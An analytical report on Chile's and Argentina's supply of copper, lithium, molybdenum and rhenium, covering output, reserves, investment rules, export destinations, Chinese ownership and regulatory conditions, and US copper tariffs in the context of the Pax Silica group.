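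Chile's molybdenum output does not always follow its copper output from year to year. In 2025, copper output fell by about 4 percent while molybdenum output rose by 9 percent. The molybdenum content of ore varies, and Polyak reports that many copper producers have upgraded their plants to recover more molybdenum. Upgrades can raise output only until the plants recover nearly all the molybdenum in the ore. If molybdenum output did fall in step with copper output in 2026, Chile would produce about 3,500 tonnes less molybdenum and 2.5 tonnes less rhenium, or 3 percent of the world's rhenium.

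Chile's rhenium figure also includes some metal from other countries' ore. Polyak notes that it covers residues from roasters in Belgium, Mexico and Peru as well as Chile. Molymet, the Chilean company that dominates the business, has roasters in Belgium and Mexico. So Chile's lead in rhenium comes partly from its processing industry, which is unusual for a country that exports much of its copper as concentrate.

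### Second or third in lithium

Chile was the second-largest lithium miner in 2024 and probably the third-largest in 2025. Sources disagree mainly because they use different years or count different things:

| What is counted | Year | Chile's output | Chile's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine output, US Geological Survey | 2024 | 48,900 tonnes of lithium | 2nd, after Australia |
| Mine output, US Geological Survey | 2025 | 56,000 tonnes of lithium | 3rd, after Australia and China |
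| Mine output, GlobalData | 2025 | 64,100 tonnes of lithium | 2nd, after Australia |
| Lithium compounds, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence | 2025 | 270,500 tonnes of LCE | 2nd, after China |

*Minerales Estratégicos de Chile* (Jara, del Real et al., 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, also ranks Chile second for 2024. GlobalData's estimate, published in Mining Technology, is the only one here that contradicts the survey for 2025. In the survey's figures, China is 6,000 tonnes ahead of Chile, but the two estimates of Chile's output differ by more than that, so third place is likely but not certain.

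China makes 63 percent of the world's lithium compounds and Chile 21 percent, according to IISD's *Commodity Profile Lithium* (2026). Compounds are produced after the lithium is extracted, and China's share is larger because its plants also process ore from Australia and elsewhere.

Chile's lithium output grew by about 15 percent in 2025, but China's grew by half. Unlike in copper, Chile is losing its position in lithium while producing more. Plusmining's *China overtakes Chile as the world's third-largest Lithium producer* (2026), whose headline should say "second-largest", attributes China's growth to new Chinese mines and brine operations. Juan Ignacio Guzmán, a Chilean mining consultant, says in the article that Chile could fall to fourth place by the end of the decade.

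### Who may mine lithium

All of Chile's significant lithium production comes from the Salar de Atacama, a salt flat in the northern desert. Two companies, the Chilean firm SQM and the American firm Albemarle, pump salty water from under the surface into shallow ponds, let the sun evaporate most of it over many months, and turn what remains into lithium carbonate and other compounds.

State ownership of minerals works differently for lithium than for copper. A private company can obtain a concession to mine copper, which gives it a strong, long-lasting legal right to the deposit. Since 1979 the law has not allowed new concessions for lithium, originally because of its possible nuclear uses. SQM and Albemarle can operate because Corfo, the state development agency, holds older rights in the Salar de Atacama and leases them to the companies.

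Elsewhere, a private company normally needs a special lithium operation contract, or CEOL, in which the state sets the conditions for exploring and producing. *Mining 2026* (Curia and Curia, 2026) reports that the government has identified 12 areas of high economic interest for such contracts and has opened four simplified procedures for awarding them. An applicant needs mining experience, enough money and at least 80 percent of the mining concessions in the area, which cover minerals other than lithium. The rule mostly prevents one company from holding the lithium contract while another has the right to mine everything else in the same salt flat.

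Argentina does grant concessions for lithium. Andrés González, an analyst at Plusmining, says in the same article that the contracts have made Chilean projects slower and legally more complex. But the contracts also let the Chilean state negotiate a share of the profits and, in the most important case, a share of the company.

That case is the joint venture between Codelco and SQM, completed in 2025, in which Codelco has a narrow majority. SQM's lease was due to end in 2030, but the agreement allows production in the Salar de Atacama to continue through 2060. Curia and Curia give the planned output as 280,000 to 300,000 tonnes of LCE a year. Chile's entire output in 2025 was about the same, since the survey's figure of 56,000 tonnes of lithium equals about 297,000 tonnes of LCE. But SQM already produces most of Chile's lithium, so much of the planned output would replace its current production.

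The second partnership would add more new supply relative to its size. Enami, a state company that mainly serves small and medium-sized mines, plans to produce 75,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year with the Anglo-Australian company Rio Tinto. That is about a quarter of Chile's present output, and it would come from outside the Salar de Atacama. In August 2026 the deal was some months late because it still needed China's approval, according to *Alianza Enami-Rio Tinto se retrasa unos meses* (Vera, 2026). The partners must then build the project, so it will probably not produce much lithium before the 2030s.

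### The National Critical Minerals Strategy

Chile's critical minerals strategy of January 2026 covers 14 minerals, some of which the country hardly produces. To count as critical, a mineral must be one of which Chile has, or could have, a significant share of world supply. It must also be either critical to other major economies or a strategic opportunity for Chile. DLA Piper lists the minerals in three groups:

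| Group | Minerals |
|---|---|
| A: Chile is already an important supplier, and other economies consider the mineral critical | Copper, lithium, molybdenum, rhenium |
| B: Chile could become an important supplier, and other economies consider the mineral critical | Cobalt, rare earths, antimony, selenium, tellurium |
| C: The mineral is a strategic opportunity for Chile, whether or not others consider it critical | Gold, silver, iron, boron, iodine |

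The International Energy Agency's summary, *National Critical Minerals Strategy* (2026), states that the order does not indicate priority. The groups differ from the American list, which includes silver and boron but not molybdenum.

Group B needs the most caution because readers could easily mistake it for a list of exports. Chile does not produce rare earths or cobalt commercially. DLA Piper says the country has significant potential in rare earths, but that is a weaker claim than having reserves. Selenium and tellurium are closer to the market, at least technically, because refineries can recover both from the sludge left when they purify copper. Their supply would depend on how much copper Chile refines at home, which fell from 1.94 million tonnes in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025.

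The strategy's objectives include investment incentives, faster permits, better geological data and the recovery of minerals from waste. Waste recovery could matter for cobalt, since old mine waste can contain metals that nobody thought worth extracting at the time. But the strategy leaves the action plan to each government. Gabriel Boric's government published the strategy less than two months before leaving office, so Kast will decide how much of it to carry out.

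### What Chile can export now, and what only later

Copper, lithium, molybdenum and rhenium are available now, as are the five minerals in group C, all of which Chile already mines. Additional supply is another matter:

- **Copper:** Cochilco's forecast for 2027 is still below the output of 2025. Large increases depend on projects that will mostly start producing in the 2030s.
- **Molybdenum and rhenium:** Plants can recover somewhat more from the same ore, but a large increase would require more copper mining.
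- **Lithium:** Output can grow within a year or two through expansions in the Salar de Atacama. GlobalData expects 67,300 tonnes in 2026, 5 percent more than its figure for 2025. New salt flats will take longer.
- **Rare earths and cobalt:** Chile has none to export until somebody opens a mine or a plant to recover them from waste.

For the next few years, Chile could send more copper to other Pax Silica members mainly by sending less to countries outside the group.

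## Which minerals does Argentina bring?

Argentina already exports lithium, and it could become a large copper exporter in the 2030s if companies build their planned mines. In 2025 it produced about 116,600 tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent (LCE), making it the world's fifth-largest lithium producer. It also produced 2,100 tonnes of copper, as much as Chile mines in three and a half hours. The often-cited figures of about 85 million tonnes of lithium and 124 million tonnes of copper are for minerals in the ground, most of which do not count as reserves.

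### Seven lithium plants

Argentine lithium output grew by 56 percent in 2025, according to the *Informe productivo de la minería argentina* (2026), the yearly report of CAEM, the chamber of mining companies. Even so, the country's seven plants ran at only 58 percent of their combined capacity of 200,770 tonnes of LCE, mainly because four of them had opened since 2024 and new lithium plants usually take several years to reach full output.

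| Plant | Controlling company | First production | Capacity, tonnes of LCE a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fénix | Rio Tinto | 1997 | 35,000 |
| Olaroz | Rio Tinto | 2015 | 42,500 |
| Cauchari-Olaroz | Ganfeng | 2023 | 40,000 |
| Centenario-Ratones | Eramet | 2024 | 24,000 |
| Sal de Oro | Posco | 2024 | 22,000 |
| Mariana | Ganfeng | 2025 | 17,000 |
| Tres Quebradas | Zijin | 2025 | 20,000 |

The companies are those listed in the Secretariat of Mining's *Portfolio of Mining Projects* (2026). Ganfeng and Zijin are Chinese. The capacities are rounded design figures, except for Fénix's, which is CAEM's total minus the other six.

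Output by plant is harder to establish. Cauchari-Olaroz made 34,100 tonnes in 2025, according to SMM's *The production capacity of Lithium Argentina will reach 235,000 tonnes in 2038* (2026). CAEM attributes 57 percent of national output to the province of Jujuy, where the only other plant is Olaroz, so Olaroz must have made about 32,000 tonnes. That leaves about 50,000 tonnes for the other five plants, most of which probably came from Fénix.

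CAEM expects between 157,500 and 190,600 tonnes in 2026. The lower end looks more likely. The official guidance is 159,000 tonnes, according to Argus Media's *Argentina to start 8 new lithium projects by 2030* (2026), and Rio Tinto had a weak first quarter. Heavy rain disrupted Olaroz and Fénix, Argus Media reported, and the company's share of production was 12,700 tonnes. That rose to 14,600 tonnes in the second quarter, according to Panorama Minero's *Rio Tinto Exceeds US$3.6 Billion in Lithium Investments in Argentina*. Rio Tinto would need about 34,000 tonnes in the second half to reach the bottom of its own guidance, 61,000 tonnes.

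New plants should help. A lithium plant with a capacity of 23,000 tonnes a year opened in the north in October, according to La República's *Argentina inaugura una nueva planta de litio que producirá 23.000 toneladas* (2026). The same month, President Javier Milei toured a new Rio Tinto plant at 4,000 meters in Catamarca province. Rio Tinto's chief executive called Argentina the base of the company's lithium strategy, Diamante (2026) reported in *Sin corte de cinta y a 4000 metros de altura*.

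### How much of the lithium counts as reserve?

The 85-million-tonne figure comes from S&P Global, which gives Argentina 85.5 million tonnes of lithium "reserves and resources" without saying whether it means lithium metal or LCE. It almost certainly means LCE, because Jaskula puts measured and indicated resources, the part of the deposits estimated with more confidence, at about 150 million tonnes of metal worldwide and 28 million in Argentina. 85.5 million tonnes of LCE contains about 16 million tonnes of metal, which is low but possible if S&P Global counts fewer projects.

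The Argentine government's total is about twice as high. *El potencial minero de Argentina* (Lucero, 2026), a presentation by the country's mining secretary, lists 165.56 million tonnes of LCE in resources and 22.99 million in reserves. The reserve figure is more reliable than the others because it nearly matches Jaskula's 4.4 million tonnes of metal, which converts to 23.3 million tonnes of LCE.

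Reserves are therefore about 27 percent of S&P Global's total, and 12 to 14 percent of the government's, depending on whether its resources already include the reserves. At different rates of production they would last for:

- 22.99 million tonnes ÷ 116,600 tonnes = 197 years at 2025 output
- 22.99 million tonnes ÷ 200,770 tonnes = 115 years at 2025 capacity
- 22.99 million tonnes ÷ 407,000 tonnes = 56 years at the output that two industry groups forecast for 2035

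Argentina has enough lithium to last for decades on any of these assumptions, so supply depends much more on how fast companies can build plants and get them working than on discovering more.

The totals also change a lot from one edition to the next. An earlier official estimate gave 197.9 million tonnes of LCE in resources and 18.6 million in reserves, according to Panorama Minero's *Argentina Updates Its Mineral Resources and Reserves*. Resources have since fallen by 32 million tonnes, while reserves have risen by more than 4 million. Reserves can rise without new discoveries when companies finish the detailed studies that turn a resource into a reserve. Most of Argentina's 66 lithium projects are far from that stage.

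Lucero ranks Argentina first in the world for lithium resources and fifth for reserves. The first-place ranking depends on combining his figure for Argentina with the US Geological Survey's figures for other countries. On the survey's figures alone, the United States is slightly ahead.

### Almost no copper yet

Argentina was a significant copper producer until recently. The Alumbrera mine produced 203,700 tonnes in its best year, 2002, and closed in 2018. Since then the country has had one small copper mine, Martín Bronce in Jujuy, and a gold mine that recovers a little copper as a by-product. The two mines exported $13 million of copper in 2025, according to CAEM.

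Lucero puts Argentina's copper reserves at 19.97 million tonnes and its resources at 117.91 million. His reserve figure is about a ninth of Chile's reserves, and about 16 percent of the 124.3 million tonnes that S&P Global gives for Argentina's reserves and resources combined. At the 1.6 million tonnes a year that Lucero expects Argentina to produce by 2035, the reserves would last twelve and a half years, so companies would have to turn a good part of the resources into reserves to keep mining. Dividing reserves by present output, as for lithium, is less useful here because Argentina has hardly any copper mines, and the result is 9,500 years.

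### Vicuña, El Pachón and Los Azules

The three projects in the table are all in San Juan province, high in the Andes near the Chilean border, and would together cost about $30 billion. The cost estimates are Lucero's. The output figures and start dates are based on the companies' plans and could easily slip.

| | Vicuña | El Pachón | Los Azules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | BHP and Lundin Mining, half each | Glencore | McEwen Copper |
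| Planned copper output a year | About 400,000 tonnes, more in the early years | About 350,000 tonnes in the first decade | About 200,000 tonnes at first, 150,000 on average |
| Cost | $17.8 billion | $9.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Environmental permit | One of two deposits, Josemaría, since 2022 | Unclear for the current plan | Since December 2024 |
| First copper | Around 2030 | Early to mid-2030s | Around 2030 |

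Vicuña combines two deposits, Josemaría and Filo del Sol, and the companies plan to spend the money over about ten years. The Secretariat of Mining lists Josemaría as under construction, but in May 2026 CAEM still counted Vicuña among six projects that could start construction in the short or medium term. Both may be right if the work so far is only preparation, such as roads and camps. Filo del Sol is at an earlier stage, with only a preliminary feasibility study.

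El Pachón and Los Azules are both at the feasibility stage, when engineers work out in detail whether and how a mine would be profitable. Los Azules is the smallest of the three, but McEwen plans to dissolve its copper out of the ore with acid and make nearly pure metal at the mine. The copper wouldn't need a smelter, which is an advantage for countries that worry about Chinese smelters.

Getting the product to port is a problem for all three. The Atlantic Council points out that Argentina's Andean mines are often more than 1,000 kilometers from an Atlantic port, while Chile's are close to the Pacific. The route through Chile would be shorter, but the companies would need roads or pipelines across the mountains and permission from a second government.

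### What RIGI offers a mining company

RIGI, the incentive regime that Congress passed in 2024, is the main reason so many of these projects have moved forward at once. It is open to investments of more than $200 million and gives each approved project:

- 30 years of stable tax, customs and currency rules
- a corporate income tax rate of 25 percent instead of 35
- no export duties after the first three years
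- the right, phased in over time, to keep its export dollars instead of having to exchange them for pesos
- international arbitration if it gets into a dispute with the state

A copper mine costs billions of dollars to build and takes years to pay that back. A company that built one in Argentina in the past risked a default, a currency collapse or a ban on sending profits abroad before it had recovered its money. RIGI reduces that risk, but Argentina made a similar promise in the 1990s, when its mining laws guaranteed fiscal stability for up to 30 years. Those laws remained in force under the Kirchner governments of 2003 to 2015, but according to the Atlantic Council, those governments undermined the guarantees by imposing capital controls and restricting profit transfers. RIGI's arbitration clause would make it more expensive, though not impossible, for a future government to do the same.

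Companies have so far proposed far more mining investment than they have carried out. In June 2026, Lucero counted nine approved mining projects worth about $10 billion, or about $50 billion including those still under review. By the end of April, companies had spent $854 million on the first six, 11 percent of what they had promised. Some of the gap is normal, because companies spend most of the money in the middle of construction. But companies also had a reason to apply before they had decided to build, because the application window was due to close in July 2026 until the government extended it by a year in February.

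By the time the government approved Tres Quebradas, RIGI covered 21 projects worth $46.7 billion, according to Panorama Minero's *Lithium Outlook to 2035*. That total includes projects in energy and other industries. All these figures are for the original RIGI, not the later "Super RIGI" scheme.

### The provinces own the minerals

Article 124 of Argentina's constitution gives the provinces original ownership of their natural resources, as Cancillería Argentina, the foreign ministry, explains in its overview of critical minerals. The federal government can offer companies lower taxes, but the provinces grant the mining concessions, decide on environmental permits and collect royalties, which federal law caps at 3 percent of the value of the ore at the mine.

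The provinces use this power differently. Jujuy, Salta and Catamarca have courted lithium companies for years, and San Juan welcomes copper mining. Chubut, in Patagonia, has banned open-pit metal mining since 2003. The ban has kept Pan American Silver from developing Navidad, one of the largest undeveloped silver deposits in the world, even under a president who strongly supports mining.

### From $6 billion of exports to $41 billion

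Argentina exported about $6.06 billion of minerals in 2025 according to CAEM, or $6.075 billion according to the foreign ministry. Gold made up 68 percent, lithium 15 percent and silver 13 percent. About two-thirds of the increase over 2024 came from gold because its price rose so much, even though the country mined 6 percent less of it.

Exports are likely to grow even faster in 2026. Economists at CAEM and the Rosario Board of Trade expect them to exceed $9 billion, an increase of more than 50 percent, Panorama Minero reported. Lithium exports nearly tripled to $1.467 billion in the first eight months of the year, Ortega reported in *Litio*. Higher prices account for a good part of the increase. CAEM expects Argentine lithium to sell for an average of $14.90 a kilogram in 2026, up from $8.70 in 2025, according to Industrial Info.

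Lucero projects $41 billion for 2035, nearly half of it from copper. He expects 1.6 million tonnes to earn more than $19.2 billion, which implies a price of about $12,000 a tonne. That price is reasonable, since Cochilco forecasts about $13,600 for 2026. The volume is much more doubtful. Vicuña, El Pachón and Los Azules would produce about 1 million tonnes a year in total if all three were running as planned. The rest would have to come from Mara, Taca Taca and other projects that nobody has started to build. The foreign ministry's estimate is nearly as high, at 1.5 million tonnes, and starts from only 5,000 tonnes in 2028. If several of these mines are late, as large copper mines often are, Argentina could miss the 2035 figure by many billions of dollars and still reach it a few years later.

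The foreign ministry expects another $11 billion or more from lithium in 2035. Lithium and Lucero's copper figure together leave about $11 billion for everything else, which would have to be mostly gold. Gold exports were $4.1 billion in 2025. Vicuña would produce gold as well as copper, but exports on that scale would probably also need a high gold price.

Lucero expects lithium capacity of 450,000 tonnes of LCE in 2030 and exports of $7.4 billion, or about $16,400 per tonne of capacity. At that price, every plant would have to run at full capacity to reach his export figure, and in 2025 they ran at 58 percent. In their joint forecast, published in Panorama Minero, CAEM and the Argentine Industrial Union expect actual output of 233,000 tonnes in 2030 and 407,000 in 2035. At $16,400 per tonne, 233,000 tonnes would earn $3.8 billion, about half of Lucero's figure.

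The industry forecast for 2030 may be too low, since CAEM's middle estimate for 2026 is already 172,700 tonnes. But the difference between the forecasts matters for Argentina's rank among lithium producers. Lucero expects the country to overtake Chile and become the third-largest producer by 2030, and Ortega reports a projection of 2029. At 233,000 tonnes, Argentina would still produce less than Chile did in 2025. The government is also more optimistic about 2035. *El “oro blanco”* (Diamante, 2026) reports that, according to the government's latest lithium study, output could grow fivefold by then, which would be more than 580,000 tonnes.

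### What Argentina can export now, and what only later

Besides lithium, Argentina can now supply gold, silver, boron and small amounts of lead and zinc. It mined 22.1 million ounces of silver in 2025, or about 690 tonnes, which was 3 percent of world output. CAEM expects silver output to fall another 11 percent in 2026 because the old mines are running out of ore. Argentina is the sixth-largest producer of boron, with 170,000 tonnes and $83 million of exports.

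The other minerals depend on new mines:

- **Copper:** Significant exports could start around 2030, when the companies hope to open Los Azules and the first part of Vicuña.
- **Uranium:** Argentina stopped mining it in the late 1990s but still has 34,250 tonnes of identified, recoverable resources. A large reactor uses roughly 200 tonnes a year. Two of the 21 projects, Don Otto and Sierra Pintada, are at the feasibility stage, and both belong to the state atomic energy commission.
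- **Rare earths:** Geologists have identified 190,000 tonnes of resources and think there could be more than 3 million. The Atlantic Council refers to Argentina's "rare earth reserves", but all four projects are in initial exploration, too early for anyone to know whether a mine would pay. The only production on record is about a tonne of monazite, a mineral that contains rare earths, from a mine in San Juan in the 1950s.

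## Where do the minerals go now, and who refines and owns them?

China is the biggest buyer of both countries' lithium and of Chile's copper concentrate, and it does most of the processing that follows. The United States buys more of Chile's refined copper than China does. Chinese companies control more than a third of Argentina's lithium capacity but none of Chile's large copper mines. Several Pax Silica members can refine copper and process lithium, though not nearly enough to replace China.

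### Export destinations

*Mercado de Concentrados e Industria de Fundiciones* (Monsalve Helfant, Ávila Cortés and Salazar Álvarez, 2026), a report for Cochilco, breaks down Chile's 2025 copper exports, with percentages measured by copper content.

| Destination | Concentrate (3.82 million tonnes of copper) | Refined copper (1.87 million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 67 | 23.8 |
| United States | Not a main buyer | 41.9 |
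| Japan | 15 | Not a main buyer |
| India | 6 | Not a main buyer |
| South Korea | 5 | 5 |
| European Union countries | 5 | 11 |
| Brazil | Not a main buyer | 11.5 |
| Others | 2 | 7 |

Pax Silica members took about 31 percent of the concentrate and 58 percent of the refined copper, counting every EU country as a member because the EU itself signed. China took 53 percent of the two products combined, and the US took 14 percent.

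The shares are more reliable than the tonnages, which add up to more copper than Chile mined that year, but the tonnage for China is consistent with Chinese trade data. SMM's *China's Copper Concentrate Imports Hit Record High in 2025* reports imports of 9.64 million tonnes of concentrate from Chile. If that concentrate contained the 2.56 million tonnes of copper in the Chilean figures, it was 26.6 percent copper, which is a normal grade.

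Chile's refined copper exports have fallen by 31 percent since 2017, and China's share of them has dropped from 44.5 percent. China has built so many smelters that it now prefers to import concentrate. China's refined copper imports from all countries fell by another 10 percent in 2025, according to SMM's *2025 Refined Copper Imports and Exports Review* (2026).

Most of Chile's and Argentina's lithium goes to China, which imported about 235,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate in 2024, roughly 185,000 from Chile and 45,000 from Argentina. Those shipments were about 70 percent of Chile's lithium output and 60 percent of Argentina's. The share of Chile's output that goes to China is a little higher, because SQM also ships lithium sulfate there to make into hydroxide. Argentina's share has probably risen since, because two more Chinese-owned plants opened in 2025. Most of the rest goes to South Korea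 and Japan.

The United States takes only about 5 percent of the two countries' combined lithium, but that covers more than 90 percent of its imports of raw lithium compounds. It needs little of these compounds because most of the lithium it imports arrives inside finished batteries.

### From an Andean mine to a cable factory

This is the usual route for a tonne of Chilean copper that leaves the mine as concentrate:

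| Step | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Mine and mill | The mill turns the ore into about 3.8 tonnes of concentrate | Chile |
| Smelter | A furnace separates the copper from iron and sulfur, and the sulfur becomes about 3 tonnes of sulfuric acid | Usually China |
| Refinery | An electric current deposits the copper as cathodes, plates that are about 99.99 percent pure | Usually China |
| Rod mill | The mill melts the cathodes and rolls the metal into rod | Usually China |
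| Cable factory | Machines draw the rod into wire and wrap it in insulation | Usually China |

The last two steps happen in China because its factories use 55.6 percent of the world's refined copper, according to Cochilco. Much of the cable made from it ends up in China's power grid.

A US data center is more likely to get Chilean copper by a route with no Chinese step. About 21 percent of Chile's output in 2025 came from mines that dissolve the copper with acid and make cathodes on site. Another 15 percent or so went through Chilean smelters. Producers can ship the cathodes directly to American rod mills. But the ore that suits the acid process is running out, and Monsalve Helfant and colleagues expect the process's share of output to fall to about 15 percent by 2034. Most of Chile's new projects will produce concentrate, unlike Los Azules in Argentina.

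### The refining gap

According to the Peruvian mining engineers, Latin America mines 38.7 percent of the world's copper and refines 10.8 percent, while China refines 45 percent. US Geological Survey data for 2024 support these figures. China refined about 12 million of the world's 27 million tonnes, or 44 percent. Chile, Peru and Mexico together mined about 37 percent and refined about 10 percent, and adding Brazil and the region's smaller producers brings both shares close to the Peruvian figures.

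The gap is wider in smelting, the step before refining. China produced 47 percent of the world's smelted copper in 2025, and Chile produced 4.2 percent. Chile's smelter output fell by 17 percent that year to 821,000 tonnes, its lowest since at least 1990.

Chilean smelters have good concentrate but high costs. After subtracting income from acid and energy, they spend $180 to process a tonne of concentrate, while Chinese smelters earn about $1. Labor costs $91 a tonne in Chile and $8 in China. Chilean plants are also smaller and stand idle more often, so they spread their fixed costs over less copper.

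A mining company normally pays a smelter a treatment charge to turn its concentrate into metal. Smelters have expanded so much faster than mines that the standard annual charge for 2026 is zero, and the charge for single shipments has gone as low as minus $125 a tonne, which means the smelter pays the mining company. Chinese plants can survive this because they sell by-products and operate at large scale. According to *Restoring the Economics of Copper Processing* (Ono 2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the growth of Chinese smelting is squeezing independent smelters worldwide, and US and allied policy has done little to stop it.

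### From lithium carbonate to a battery

Lithium is different because Chile and Argentina do much of the refining themselves. Most of their lithium carbonate leaves the country as a white powder that is pure enough for batteries, or nearly so. A tonne of it then goes through three more steps to become the type of battery common in data center storage:

1. A cathode factory mixes the carbonate with iron and phosphate compounds and heats them, which makes about four tonnes of lithium iron phosphate. This almost always happens in China.
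2. A cell factory coats metal foil with the powder, adds a graphite electrode and fills the cell with a liquid that conducts lithium. This usually happens in China, which makes more than three-quarters of the world's battery cells.
3. An assembly plant packs the cells into a container with cooling and electronics. This happens in China or near the customer. Tesla, for example, assembles its Megapacks in California, largely from Chinese cells.

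At 0.6 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the tonne is enough for about 1.7 megawatt-hours of storage. That would run a one-megawatt cabinet of AI processors for an hour and forty minutes.

### What Chinese companies own

Chinese companies control three of the seven lithium plants that Argentina had in 2025, with 38 percent of capacity (77,000 of 200,770 tonnes). Ganfeng owns all of Mariana and Zijin owns all of Tres Quebradas, so they decide how much those two plants produce and who gets it, within the limits of their permits.

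Ganfeng owns about 47 percent of Cauchari-Olaroz, the Swiss-based company Lithium Argentina about 45 percent, and the province of Jujuy the remaining 8.5 percent. The two companies each have the right to buy roughly half of the output, and Ganfeng acquired rights to part of Lithium Argentina's half when it helped finance the project. Ganfeng can therefore buy well over half of the lithium, even though it is a minority shareholder.

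More purchases may follow. In June 2026, a Chinese company was still waiting for Beijing's permission to invest abroad so that it could buy a project in Salta province, according to SMM's *Hualian Holdings' Arizaro Lithium Mine Acquisition Extended To August*.

In Chile, the most important Chinese holding is Tianqi's stake in SQM, which was about 20 percent according to Reuters' *Australia regulator extends approval deadline for SQM-Hancock's $1.1bn bid for Azure* (2024). The stake gives Tianqi dividends and board seats, but no right to lithium. A 2018 settlement with Chile's competition authority bars Tianqi from putting its own employees on the board and limits its access to sensitive information.

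Tianqi had little influence when SQM formed its joint venture with Codelco. It argued in the Chilean courts that SQM's shareholders should have had a vote, but had not succeeded as of December 2025, according to a news story reposted on the blog plawiuk (2025). Codelco owns half of the venture, Novandino Litio, which is now operating, plus one share, but SQM keeps operational control until 2031, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *SQM's Atacama lithium operation secured to 2060 with Codelco partnership approval*. Tianqi's indirect share is therefore about 10 percent. The Chilean state earns far more from the lithium than Tianqi does. In the first nine months of 2026, Novandino recorded $903 million in taxes and $983 million in lease payments to Corfo, according to El Dínamo's *Novandino Litio registra aportes a Chile por más de US$2 mil millones* (2026).

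Japanese companies own much more of Chile's copper mines than Chinese companies do. They hold 12.5 percent of Escondida, 40 percent of Los Pelambres and 30 percent of Centinela, and Japanese smelters buy Chilean concentrate under long-term contracts. China buys over four times as much Chilean concentrate as Japan does, without owning the mines. Ownership doesn't determine where lithium goes either, since Rio Tinto and Albemarle also sell to Chinese customers.

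### Why Enami and Rio Tinto need China's approval

China, like the United States and the European Union, reviews mergers and joint ventures between companies with large sales on its territory, even when the companies and their assets are foreign. That is the most likely reason for its review of Enami and Rio Tinto's lithium venture in Chile. Rio Tinto sells most of its iron ore to China, and Enami sells copper abroad.

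The Codelco-SQM venture also needed approval from several governments because the companies operate in global markets, as *Codelco-SQM lithium deal clears last major hurdle after China greenlight* explained. Argus Media instead attributed the Chinese review to Tianqi's stake in SQM. Rio Tinto also has a Chinese shareholder, the state company Chinalco, which owns about 11 percent, but a minority stake like that does not normally trigger a review. The companies could in theory ignore the Chinese regulator, but they would risk fines and trouble in their biggest market.

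As of early December 2026, China has not approved the deal, and the deal itself is in danger:

- In July 2025 the companies signed what Argus' *Rio Tinto, Chile's Enami officially form Li JV* (2025) described as a binding agreement. Rio Tinto would have 51 percent and Enami 49 percent, and they expected to close in the first half of 2026.
- By 17 July 2026, Chile's own competition authority had approved it, as BioBioChile's *FNE aprueba alianza entre Enami y Rio Tinto para explotar litio* (2026) reported.
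- In August, Enami's chief told lawmakers that the Chinese review would take a few months longer, according to Reuters' *Chile's ENAMI says China antitrust review of Rio Tinto lithium project delayed* (2026). He expected production to start in 2032 at 35,000 tonnes a year and reach the planned 75,000 three years later.
- On 11 November, China's approval was the only one missing, but Enami's board had twice decided not to renew the underlying memorandum, which was due to expire on 23 November, as reported in Ibarra (2026), *Peligra deal entre Enami y Rio Tinto por Salares Altoandino*.
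- Later that month Enami extended the agreement by one month, according to Ibarra (2026), *Enami extiende en un mes vigencia de acuerdo con Rio Tinto*. It will probably run out just before Christmas unless the board extends it again.

China also attached conditions when it approved the Codelco-SQM venture in November 2025. It required the companies to keep their existing contracts, supply minimum amounts each year, respect price ceilings and report every six months for ten years, according to MLex (2025). Reuters' *China grants conditional approval for Codelco-SQM lithium joint venture* (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that the companies "should not turn down, restrict or delay" deliveries to Chinese customers if supply changes significantly. Codelco described the obligation more mildly, as an offer of "certain minimum quantities" on fair terms, according to *The shadow of Minmetals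 looming over the lithium agreement* (Marchetti, 2025).

Rogel Arellano's *Chinese conditions on the SQM–Codelco agreement divide analysts over their scope* reports that analysts disagree about how much the conditions matter, and that some consider ten years unusually long. SQM says the conditions match what it already does. That is plausible while China is its main market, but the conditions would make it harder to redirect the lithium if Pax Silica members wanted more of it. Chile's largest lithium producer thus has a binding commitment to supply China until 2035 and no commitments under the Pax Silica Declaration.

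China is now seeking something similar for copper. Anglo American and the Canadian company Teck, which both have large mines in Chile, want to merge. China's regulator has asked for a steady flow of concentrate in return for its approval, according to Reuters' *China demands copper supply commitments for Anglo Teck merger approval* (2026). The request includes concentrate sold through traders. The merged company would supply only about 5 percent of the world's copper, and every other regulator has approved the merger, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *全球矿业巨头要合并，中国提出一个条件* (2026).

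China set a precedent in 2013 when it approved Glencore's takeover of Xstrata on condition that the merged company sell the Las Bambas copper project in Peru and keep to certain supply and price terms, according to ION Analytics. A Chinese group bought the project.

### US copper tariffs

The United States has charged a 50 percent tariff on semi-finished copper, such as pipes, rod and wire, since August 2025. Cochilco noted at the time that refined copper and concentrate were exempt. The rules were broadly the same in July 2026, when the tariff was 50 percent on products made mainly of copper and 25 percent on goods derived from them, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs*. The Commerce Department was planning a process for adding more products to the tariff.

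Chile pays little of this tariff because it exports mostly cathodes and concentrate. But the tariff discourages companies from making rod or cable in Chile for American customers, because it applies to those products and not to the cathodes they are made from.

The bigger risk for Chile is a tariff on refined copper. Washington had considered rates of 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028 but had announced nothing by 29 September, according to SMM's *The U.S. Copper Tariff Trade Is Fading* (2026). Officials worried that a tariff would raise manufacturers' costs before the midterm elections, according to Renshaw and Scheyder's *White House copper tariff plan stalls amid affordability concerns, sources say* (2026). In mid-October traders were still waiting for a decision.

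A 15 percent tariff would cost about $2,000 a tonne at the copper price Cochilco expects, about $13,600 a tonne, or $1.6 billion a year on the 780,000 tonnes that Chile shipped to the United States in 2025. If the tariff applied to every country, American buyers would probably pay most of it, since US mines and smelters could not quickly replace the imports. The tariff would hurt Chile more if Washington exempted one of its competitors.

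The mere threat of a US tariff has already changed Chile's trade. Traders rushed copper into the United States to get ahead of the tariff, and US stockpiles have passed 1 million tonnes, according to *Trump tariff threat built a US copper mountain* (Smith, 2026). That is about fifteen months of Chilean shipments at the 2025 rate. So the US share of 42 percent partly reflects stockpiling, and it could fall when buyers start using up the stock.

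### Could other Pax Silica members do the refining?

Japan smelts about 1.5 million tonnes of copper a year, the second most of any country. South Korea, India, Germany, Sweden, Finland, Poland, Spain, Australia, Kazakhstan and the United States also have smelters. All of these countries have the technology they need.

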